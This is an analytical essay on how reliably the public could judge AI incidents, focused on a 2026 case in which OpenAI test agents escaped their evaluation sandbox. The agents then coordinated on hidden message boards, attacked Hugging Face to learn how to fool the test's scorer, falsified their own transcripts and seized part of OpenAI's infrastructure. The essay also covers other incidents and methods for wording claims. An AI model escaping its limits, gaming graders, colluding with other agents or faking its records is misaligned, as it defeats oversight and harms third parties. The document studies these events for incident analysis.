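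On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the proxy and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the credentials the agents had taken, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used. Four days later the agents had found another way to leave messages.

Nobody could have discovered any of this from Hugging Face's logs. With this information, the incident's start date depended on what counted as the beginning. The agents had misused the proxy since May, but the earliest action in Hugging Face's reconstruction was on 9 July, and the agents entered its production systems on 11 July.

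It also changed the likely number of agents. Hugging Face had mentioned "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" on 16 July, but a single agent can use many sandboxes, and the timeline of 27 July referred to "an autonomous AI agent". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the number in its title, which became public on 26 August, with an earlier belief that there were "one or two" agents. Anyone who had followed the talk should have given up that belief three weeks sooner, because more than two agents must have been sharing the message board, but they would not have known how many there were.

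The talk made OpenAI look worse than its admission of 21 July had, because that post mentioned neither the outage nor the message board. Somebody at OpenAI must have known about the messages by 4 July in order to delete them. It was not clear from the public timeline whether anyone understood then that agents were cooperating, or that some had been online since May. Knowing that a proxy had been broken into also did not mean knowing that OpenAI's models were attacking another company, and OpenAI did not make that connection for another 16 days.

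Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's description of the messages, in which the agents discussed needing more information to complete their impossible tasks and reasoned that it might be on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. This was the most direct evidence of motive so far, but OpenAI had chosen which messages to describe. Willison also noticed that the speakers called the May activity a training run and mentioned a reward signal, whereas OpenAI had described the July incident as an evaluation. He thought the May run probably was training but could not check.

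### Two repositories that anyone could open

The agents had stored files in public repositories on Hugging Face. Analysts who run a threat-monitoring service found two of these repositories open to any visitor, and SC Media carried their report as sponsored content. The report is undated, but it cites the companies' statements from late July. The analysts catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. They did not run the tools or enter anyone's systems.

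These files are strong evidence that the agents had particular tools and had copied particular data. Upload times show the order of many of the steps. The files also show that the agents had left working credentials where any stranger could have taken them, a harm that the companies' summaries did not emphasise. Hugging Face had submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software, so other researchers with a subscription can check the analysts' work.

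The upload times cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the 108-hour campaign. The analysts retrieved 94% of the objects in two repositories, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the attack those objects cover.

Nor were those hours typical. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions on each day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total |
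|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

The window runs from late afternoon on 11 July, the busiest day, into the early hours of 12 July. At each day's average rate, it would contain about 2,500 actions, or 14% of the total, and only some involved the two repositories. The files don't reliably show how fast the agents usually worked. They also don't cover the escape from OpenAI, which came earlier, or the clean-up on the last day. The analysts acknowledge most of these limits but also write that the repositories were public "for the duration of the campaign", which upload times from one evening can't establish.

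The files are useful evidence of the agents' motive because they did not come through OpenAI. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for the names of the benchmark and the group that publishes its grading service. Suppose the probability of finding such a tool is 0.5 if the agents wanted to pass the test and 0.01 if they were stealing data in general. The likelihood ratio is then 50 in favor of the agents wanting to pass the test.

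The analysts worried that the rest of the toolkit was much broader than the goal required, and wrote that nothing in it ruled out an actor with wider aims. That is true, but an agent looking for a file in an unfamiliar network might also collect everything it could. If the broad toolkit has a probability of 0.8 under the narrow motive and 0.95 under the wide one, it reduces the combined likelihood ratio only from 50 to about 42.

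### The links that Parse found

A much larger set of public traces came to light a month after OpenAI's technical report. During the attack, the agents had used link-shortening services to store fragments of programs and messages. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reconstructs part of the attack from these links. Three of its authors work at Parse, a start-up that turns websites into data for developers. According to *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, a New York Times story published in DT Next, Parse's engineers began searching because they suspected that the agents had used Parse's service. The agents had not, but the engineers found the links during the search.

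*I sistemi OpenAi hanno cercato aggirare il 'non sono un robot'* (2026), a story from the Italian news agency AGI, reports totals of about 900,000 links and 60,000 programs and messages. That averages 15 links per program or message, so the number of links greatly overstates how many things the agents tried. Unlike the files in the two repositories, the links span the whole campaign, from 9 to 13 July, but they cover only what the agents sent through those services.

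Hugging Face told the researchers that the reconstructed activity matched what it had observed. This corroborates the reconstruction because the company was comparing the links with logs that Parse did not have. OpenAI's comment that the activity was consistent with its own investigation is weaker corroboration, since its spokesperson added that the company had not yet reviewed the report.

The main limit is that the links preserve what the agents wrote, not what happened when they ran it. A program for downloading messages is evidence of an attempt. One of the report's headings states that agents "accessed and searched" Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, whereas DT Next and AGI describe only attempts. The stronger claim would need evidence of a result, such as a downloaded message or an entry in Hugging Face's logs.

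All of these links existed in July, and by 25 August anyone who knew where to look could have found them, but apparently nobody had put them together. An outsider might have argued in August that the agents had probably not tried something because no source mentioned it. That argument would have relied on a gap in the published accounts that a few engineers later filled without any inside access.

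### Stunt, rogue AI or human decisions

Many people at first thought OpenAI's admission was a marketing stunt. Alderson thought most of the commentary he had read took this view, and Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one Hacker News discussion, though some of the commenters may have been rejecting the idea. The suspicion had a basis, since AI companies have often promoted models by calling them dangerous. OpenAI's post also referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of model performance and encouraged security teams to apply for access.

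On 21 July there was already strong evidence that the incident was not invented. Hugging Face had published first, without naming OpenAI, and had called in law enforcement. It had also said that commercial models refused to help with its investigation and that it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. Alderson asked why a campaign coordinated with OpenAI would advertise its competitors so well. JFrog, a third company, then confirmed that the flaw was real by repairing it. After Parse's report came out, the blogger thezvi was still arguing with people who believed the incident was a stunt.

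The post supports a milder version of the theory, in which OpenAI used a real and embarrassing incident to promote its products. This is no reason to doubt that the intrusion happened.

The "rogue AI" interpretation appeared almost immediately. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the idea to OpenAI, but the company's post did not use the word "rogue". The best argument for this interpretation is that nobody had told the models to leave the test or attack another company, and that they kept finding new routes. The talk on 5 August strengthened that argument by revealing that the agents had replaced their message board after OpenAI removed it.

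The models were "rogue" in the sense that they acted outside what the developer had authorised, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they had turned against people or had some larger aim of their own. They were searching for material about a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said in a Fortune story (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Alderson also quoted ExploitGym's instructions, which tell a model to break into a target server. The models extended that task to a company that was not part of it.

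Dubach argues that human decisions explain the intrusion. People chose the goal, tools, computing budget and permissions, and switched off safeguards. In his view, developers can only ask a model to stay inside a boundary through a prompt, but can enforce one with a network rule. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris Worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. The talk also supported Dubach's explanation, because OpenAI had dealt with a break-in at the proxy on 4 July and the agents could still reach the proxy afterwards.

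The evidence counted clearly against the idea that the incident was invented. It could not settle whether "rogue AI" or "human decisions" was the better explanation, because the two answer different questions. OpenAI's choices explain why the models were able to reach Hugging Face, and the models' choices explain why they did. Both were probably necessary for the intrusion, as the permissions and Kiro's decision probably were for Amazon's December outage. Running other models in the same environment would have shown how much the intrusion depended on these particular models. Anthropic later ran a test of that kind for its own incidents, but as of 25 August no such test was public for OpenAI's.

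### The position on 25 August

A careful outsider who had read all of this, apart from Parse's later work, would have believed the following:

1. Identity: the intruder was GPT-5.6 Sol together with an unreleased OpenAI prototype. This was close to certain for the company and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the prototype had no public name and, by OpenAI's account, was not Astra.
2. Number of agents: there were many, and they shared messages and credentials. Nobody outside had a reliable figure.
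3. Motive: the agents wanted material that would help them complete or pass a test. OpenAI's account, the data they took and the tools they left behind all supported this, but it was unclear whether they had found the solutions they needed.
4. Route: they left the test through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, crossed OpenAI's research systems to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face from an unsecured machine on Modal. The outline was well supported, though the part inside OpenAI depended on the company's word.
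5. Start date: the earliest recovered action of the campaign was on 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face on 11 July. Agents had been misusing the proxy since May.
6. OpenAI's prior knowledge: by 4 July the company knew that its proxy had suffered a break-in, and it had deleted the agents' messages. It connected its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, and nobody outside knew how much its staff had understood in between.

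## The Hugging Face intrusion: what access changed and what it left open

Two accounts that drew on OpenAI's internal records appeared on 26 August 2026. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other was by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The three had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Readers can use the two accounts to check what a careful outsider would have believed the day before. The accounts contradict each other in places, so access left some questions unresolved.

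### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI and the three investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any cooperation between agents, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, and it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

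OpenAI invited the researchers for two days at the end of July and twice more in August. They started the first visit with about 80 transcripts and ended it with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the selection, they drew random messages from their copy of the agents' message board and looked among the transcripts for the one in which an agent had written each message. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and found that the 285 transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

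For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts found by a simple search for the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. With a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could be as low as about 95%, but that is well above the earlier 30%.

Without the message board, the investigators might not have known how much they were missing. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said they learned only on their last day how the agents had organised themselves. They also discovered on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. A report published after the first visit would have lacked these two main findings, even though the investigators had inside access.

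The table compares how much different people could see.

| Who | Main records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider on 25 August | Company statements, Hugging Face's timeline, files in two public repositories | Nearly everything inside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| The investigators after two visits | About 285 transcripts and the message board | About 70% of the relevant activity |
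| The investigators after three visits | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Other dates, and the main model itself |
| OpenAI | Its training, evaluation and security records, and its staff | Some activity lost when agents' machines reset |

### Checking the beliefs of 25 August

| Subject | Belief on 25 August | What the two reports added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | The prototype made up about 95% of the agents involved | Held |
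| Number of agents | Many, sharing messages | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Held, but without a figure |
| Motive | Material that would help them pass a test | Most seem to have wanted details of how the test's scorer worked | Held in outline |
| Route | Artifactory, then OpenAI's research systems, then the machine on Modal | Artifactory itself gave them internet access | The middle step failed |
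| Start date | Misuse of the proxy since May, attack in July | A first file on the proxy on 20 April, a first message on 12 May | Held for the messages |
| OpenAI's knowledge | A break-in at the proxy, known by 4 July | Staff had seen unsanctioned messages and internet access in late May | Incomplete, and off by a day |

The beliefs that held did so largely because the Black Hat talk of 5 August had already revealed the message board and the activity in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that many details in OpenAI's report were already public. The beliefs that changed most on 26 August were about the number of agents, their motive and what OpenAI's staff had known.

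OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack still stands, but it covered less than it seemed to. OpenAI disclosed that a different internal model in Astra's family had taken part in an attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

**Number of agents.** The raw copy of the message board contained about 1.2 million entries because the agents had broken files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators reassembled the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, and estimated that a few thousand more remained unsorted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, so the 1,200 agents were a small minority. But once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in.

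In OpenAI's first account, the models got online mainly by moving through its research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. In the technical report, the proxy fetched outside material for them from 8 July. One agent broke out of its sandbox into the underlying machine but still could not get online until it went through the proxy. Agents did spread through OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but OpenAI says this played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. One account of the Black Hat talk also linked the July escape to a flaw that let agents run their own commands on the proxy, but OpenAI dates the use of such a flaw to 13 July, five days after the agents got online.

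The intrusion's start date became less clear, because OpenAI's agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts for weeks before the earliest action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. On 13 May an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential, and on 26 May other agents used exposed credentials to create repositories there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion.

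### What the agents wanted

OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models went to Hugging Face for the test solutions. This was a natural reading, and Cotra began the investigation assuming it was right.

The explanation in the transcripts was stranger. The agents wanted to find out how the ExploitGym scorer worked so that they could fool it. To pass an ExploitGym task, a model must submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended software flaw. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way.

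OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An outsider could not have learned this from Hugging Face's logs, or even from OpenAI's list of stolen files.

The evidence for this motive varies in quality. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and agents that joined in a single hour are not a random sample of the 700.

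A better argument is that agents that could already generate the flags had little use for an answer key. This argument isn't conclusive, because a genuine solution might have helped an agent fake a convincing one. But most of the tasks the agents discussed probably had no genuine solution.

OpenAI published a different explanation on the same day, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. It wrote that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer. Both groups had access to the transcripts, so access did not guarantee agreement about motive.

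*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the breach reached an answer key. It contrasts OpenAI's initial claim that it did with the investigators' finding that the attack was aimed at the scorer. Both could be true, since the agents could have found answers while looking for something else. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar test, but this doesn't show that they obtained answers to their own tasks.

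The outsider's broader wording, "material that would help them pass a test", is true under either explanation. Writing "They stole the answers" would have been a mistake. One of the tools left in the open repositories searched for the publisher of the benchmark's grading service, which was a public hint about the scorer, but reading it correctly would have taken some luck.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

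Somebody at OpenAI knew about the agents' messages by 4 July. After the Black Hat talk, this seemed to follow from the company having deleted the messages, but that reasoning was wrong. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the proxy failed late on 4 July and that responders found signs of a break-in the next day. They took the proxy offline, kept its storage and replaced it with a new copy on 6 July. The agents could no longer see the messages because the new copy was empty. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know at that point that the message board existed.

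Other employees did know. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using the proxy to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The claim that "OpenAI knew" is too vague to be simply true or false, because some staff knew about the messages weeks before the attack, while the people deciding whether to restart the tests apparently did not. The Indian Express overstated the case when it said the agents went on for two months "without anyone realizing" what they were doing. But outsiders were right that OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

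OpenAI had earlier offered the reassurance that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to the technical report, an internal alert went off on 19 July, but it concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems.

These admissions are against OpenAI's interest, which makes them more credible. But the claim that the leaders were unaware protects them, and nobody independent has confirmed the claim because the investigators had agreed not to assess how OpenAI responded.

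### The evidence about causes

Outsiders could establish that the agents had escaped, but they had little evidence of why so many had tried. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test. These were only 22% of the tasks, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. If those percentages count each task once, an unsolved task was much more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

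(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47 times

This is strong evidence that impossible or very difficult tasks contributed to the behaviour, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because agents also tend to work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. It found that probing of infrastructure became more common during one of the runs that produced the prototype, and that some agents were rewarded for getting results this way. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased. An outsider could hardly have discovered this, because the evidence comes from training transcripts. The finding also rests on OpenAI's analysis alone, since the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose.

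Forlini pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. According to a summary by Wijk and colleagues, the prompt told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise. The summary is enough to show that the attack went against the instructions, but outsiders would need the full prompt to judge how clearly OpenAI had worded the limits.

### Falsified records and credulous readers

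Access to transcripts is most valuable when they are accurate, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified at least one entry in about 7% of them (at least 96 of roughly 1,300). An agent would appear to run one command while a hidden program ran another or supplied a false result. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

The 7% is a share of transcripts, not of recorded actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting an earlier part of its transcript, and the agents showed little interest in changing their recorded reasoning. The known falsifications could therefore have little effect on the count of 700 attackers or the main sequence of events.

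But the figure is a minimum, because the AI classifier that searched for falsified entries missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board. More skilful falsifications would also be harder to find, so failing to find any is weak evidence that there were none. The best protection is to compare the transcripts with records that the agents did not control. For example, the investigators estimated that an agent first ran its own command on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI's timeline puts it at 16:07.

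OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This statement is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but Wijk and colleagues thought a scorer would probably have used transcripts like the ones they received. The investigators have better evidence on the narrower question of whether agents altered any real transcripts, because they describe specific examples.

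Angulo and colleagues sensibly conclude that people who run such tests need someone to monitor the environment's boundary separately, because the transcript of a model that may have broken out can't show that the boundary held.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. Wijk told a reporter, in a story The Indian Express carried, that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often adopted the reasoning of the agents it was studying.

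One model summarised an episode in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another model invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart. The investigators caught these mistakes, though some took a while, and they expect that others remain. They noticed no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out.

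These problems affect some findings more than others. A program can count messages, and the investigators could check how complete their transcripts were by tracing a sample. To classify motives, they had to judge what each agent meant, so the 60% and 30% figures are among the weakest in their report. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, has the same weakness. A credulous reader is likely to miss deception, and the investigators warned that their scans could have overlooked stronger cases.

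### What the investigation left out

OpenAI would not let the investigators query the prototype. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not change the conditions and see whether the same model would attack again. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data.

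The investigators' copy of the message board ran to 19 July and showed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the board and sent many more messages. They did not investigate these messages because the agreed period ended on 13 July. In the days that followed, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and may have exposed some of it to the internet. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events, though the company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

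Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the reporter that the investigation had covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. His criticism is more credible because one of the investigators worked for him. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that outsiders get access to the systems of nuclear and aviation companies, which also have intellectual property to protect.

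Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they were aware a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell what a less constrained version would have contained.

They reply to the critics that early access was very valuable, even with these limits. OpenAI's investigation was still going on, its staff answered questions, and it supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. The results support them, because without the visits the public would probably have had only OpenAI's explanation of the motive, and would not have known that agents had falsified transcripts. The critics are also right about the scope, because a developer that chooses the dates can leave out the worst days, intentionally or not.

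The limits matter most for OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and that the safeguards around its public products can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Both claims may be true, but the investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards, and an outsider can't repeat either test.

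Access also left at least one major event unexplained. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the following day, so the attack may have slowed mainly for a reason unrelated to anyone's defences.

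### Evidence that appeared later

The links that Parse's engineers found became public a month after the two reports. They held about 60,000 programs and messages, nearly as many as the 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

Wijk and colleagues had concluded from a scan of the transcripts by AI models that places outside the proxy probably held only a small minority of the agents' relevant communication. After the later discovery, that estimate needs checking against records they did not have, and nobody has published a comparison of the two collections. The discovery doesn't prove them wrong, because many of the items were programs that the agents wanted to run, and a program is not necessarily a message to another agent.

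## Which kinds of claim held up, and how to write them

How reliable a claim is depends on what kind of claim it is, as well as on the access behind it. In July, a newspaper reader could have said that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. That claim is more reliable than the OpenAI investigators' estimate of how many agents cared most about the scorer, even though the investigators saw far more than any outsider.

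The table sorts the main claims from the seven cases. A claim counts as confirmed if someone with first-hand knowledge made or accepted it and nothing later contradicted it.

| Kind of claim | Confirmed | Revised | Refuted | Never settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | All seven cases | Amazon (the company placed the other disruption outside AWS) | Hugging Face (that the attack was a stunt) | None |
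| Sequence | Hugging Face (Reuters' dates for the intrusion) | Hugging Face (when the misuse of the proxy began) | None | Matplotlib (when the combative lines entered the agent's file) |
| Mechanism | Grok in May (an edited prompt); evaluation breaches (open internet access) | Grok in July (an instruction, but a different one); Hugging Face (the way to the internet) | None | Mythos (the flaw); Amazon (the deletion by Kiro) |
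| Cause | None in full | Evaluation breaches (Anthropic's view that the models were not mainly at fault) | None | Grok, Amazon, Meta, Mythos, Hugging Face |
| Extent | Hugging Face (that there were many agents) | Evaluation breaches (three incidents at Anthropic became four); espionage campaign (the request rate) | Hugging Face (one or two agents) | Espionage campaign (Claude's 80 to 90%); Amazon (13 hours or "brief") |
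| Actor and motive | Hugging Face (an AI agent) | Hugging Face (from the test's solutions to its scorer) | Hugging Face (a jailbroken or open-weight model) | Espionage campaign (the Chinese state); matplotlib (whether the agent acted alone); Grok in May (who edited the prompt) |

Claims that something happened held up best because a security failure usually leaves traces with several parties, any of which could expose a made-up account. A detailed public account is therefore much more likely to appear if the failure happened than if it didn't.

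Times are reliable where software recorded them automatically, before anyone knew they would matter. The start date of an incident is less reliable, because a victim's log begins with the first event the victim could see, and other parties' records tend to show an earlier start.

Counts have a similar weakness. Finding a fourth case disproves a claim of "only three", but no search can prove that claim, which is the asymmetry Herley described. Counts therefore tend to rise as people keep looking. Rates and percentages can move in either direction, as with Anthropic's corrected request rate.

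When outsiders had to explain how a failure happened, they were fairly good at naming the component involved but bad at naming the exact flaw or line of text. Public documentation and a product's history of known faults narrow down the component much more than they narrow down the exact flaw or text.

Nobody fully established the cause of a failure, because the public traces usually fit the rival explanations equally well, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Where two conditions were both necessary, people could still disagree about which one to call the cause even if they had every log.

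An actor's behaviour often shows what sort of actor it is. Hugging Face, for example, could tell that its intruder was a machine. But a victim's logs contain little evidence of who instructed an agent, or why.

Seven chosen cases can show patterns like these, but they can't establish rates. The first row was bound to look good because the list only includes cases where a failure happened. Even if the seven had been drawn at random, seven successes out of seven would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with this kind of claim being wrong up to about 35% of the time.

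A larger sample shows that claims that an incident occurred sometimes fail. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to collect 253 records of agent incidents and check each against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, could not confirm 7, and found 2 that conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

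### Coarse claims and fine ones

Most of the 76 corrections were to a number, a date or a model's name, and did not overturn the incident being described. This suggests that general claims tend to hold up even when specific details are wrong. Some of the errors may have come from the agents that wrote the records.

Part of the rule follows from logic. If a precise claim implies a vaguer one, the vaguer one is at least as probable. For example, "An instruction caused Grok's replies in July" is true whenever "the 'politically incorrect' sentence caused them" is true, and it is also true if a different instruction caused them.

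The rest of the rule is unreliable. A coarse claim is unsafe when the evidence doesn't cover everything the claim includes. Hugging Face's guess about its intruder covered two broad classes of model and was still wrong, because it left out a developer running its own model. "There were no other incidents" sounds modest but covers every transcript the company holds. A precise claim is safe when the evidence rules out similar alternatives, and some precise claims did hold up, including Reuters' dates and the explanation Willison tested for why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions.

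Wang and colleagues' labels also suggest that the advantage of coarse questions can be smaller than it looks. The researchers had a model relabel 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels. Its labels matched the first ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases (92%), but on the root cause in only 55 (76%). Since most of the incidents had no attacker, two careless labellers would often agree on that question by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was practically the same for both questions, at 0.68 for the attacker and 0.70 for the root cause. Agreement between labellers doesn't show that either was right, though.

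Coarse claims are safer, but an analyst can make a claim so coarse that it is useless. "Something went wrong during an OpenAI test" would have remained true through every disclosure of the summer, but it would not have helped anyone. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203, directs American intelligence analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

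One way to find the strongest wording the evidence supports is to write several versions, from weak to strong, and check what evidence favours each version over the previous one. The table does this for the motive of the Hugging Face agents, using the information outsiders had on 25 August.

| Wording | Evidence for it over the line above |
|---|---|
| The agents wanted something from Hugging Face | – |
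| They wanted material that would help them pass a test | One of their tools searched for the benchmark by name |
| They wanted the test's solutions | OpenAI's statement alone |
| They stole the solutions | Nothing clear, because the published accounts disagreed |

An analyst should claim only "material that would help them pass a test" and report the search for solutions as OpenAI's account. The transcripts later pointed to the scorer, which fits the analyst's wording but not the two stronger versions.

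An analyst can check that a claim isn't empty by naming a finding that would prove it wrong. The description "material that would help them pass a test" would have been wrong if the agents had been collecting customer data to sell. If the analyst can't think of such a finding, the wording is too weak.

An analyst can be cautious without being vague. A lower bound such as "at least three developers" gives a definite number and stays correct if the count rises. Attaching a probability to a precise claim lets the analyst state it without asserting it as fact.

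### What experts could infer from 41 incidents

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to infer causes from public reports systematically. ("Open source" here means publicly known.) Researchers and engineers with PhD-level training labelled 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database, about an eighth of its contents at the time. For each incident they worked through these steps:

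1. Read the reports and label the system's goal, such as translation.
2. Look up earlier incidents in the database that involved the same goal.
3. Infer the methods the system probably used, such as a particular kind of neural network, from the reports, the earlier incidents and general technical knowledge.
4. Look up incidents that involved the same methods, and infer the technical causes of the failure in the same way.
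5. Link each label to passages in the reports, explain the reasoning, and mark the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more certain than average.

The experts marked 48.7% of the labels "known" and 51.3% "potential". Pittaras and McGregor don't say how this split varied between goals, methods and causes, but they report averages of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes per incident. That makes about 304 labels in total. About 155 of them were causes, and about 156 of the 304 were marked "potential". The two counts would be this close if the experts had marked every cause "potential" and almost every other label "known". The match could be a coincidence, but it fits the paper's remark that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, while a system's goals are nearly always known.

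The analyst uses earlier incidents as priors, meaning starting estimates to adjust for the details of the case. This is sensible when somebody has established what happened in those incidents. If most translation failures with a known cause came from unrepresentative training data, a new translation failure may well have the same cause.

It becomes circular when the earlier labels are guesses. Suppose an expert guesses the cause of one translation incident, a colleague finds that label and repeats it for the next, and this continues until ten incidents have the same label. The database then appears to show that the cause is very common. An analyst who treated the ten labels as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Since all ten come from one guess, the right multiplier is at most 2. This is the problem of shared origin again, but it is harder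 to notice because the labels are attached to ten different incidents.

To avoid copying earlier labels, experts could take their priors only from those with a confidence label of "known". They could also label each incident once before looking at similar incidents and again afterwards, and keep both sets of labels. Any trend that appears only in the second set may come from copying.

The AI Incident Database still uses the taxonomy and pairs its labels with the same two confidence terms because news reports often lack technical details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the taxonomy as a guide to applying expert knowledge under uncertainty. The original figures show how often experts were unsure, but Pittaras and McGregor didn't check their "potential" labels against later evidence, so the figures don't measure the experts' accuracy.

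*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most arose from the way people used the systems. This finding may partly reflect what outsiders could see, since public reports show how someone used a chatbot much more readily than how its developer trained it.

### Keeping a record of claims

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) covers the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's evaluation breaches, and was written while the companies were still investigating. Siddik marked every factual statement about the incidents with a "P" for preliminary unless someone had independently corroborated it, and listed 13 of these statements in a claim ledger with their sources. The mark records the state of the evidence, not how plausible the claim is. Another table lists what each company's account does not establish, such as how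 often incidents of this kind happen.

The ledger's weakness is that all 13 entries have the same mark. OpenAI's admission that its models were involved was close to certain, while the number of incidents at Anthropic depended on how well one company had searched. A more useful ledger would also give dates, the basis for each claim and what would overturn it. The table does this for three of Siddik's entries.

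| Claim | Source | Basis | What would overturn it | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | An admission that the victim endorsed | Logs pointing to somebody else | Held |
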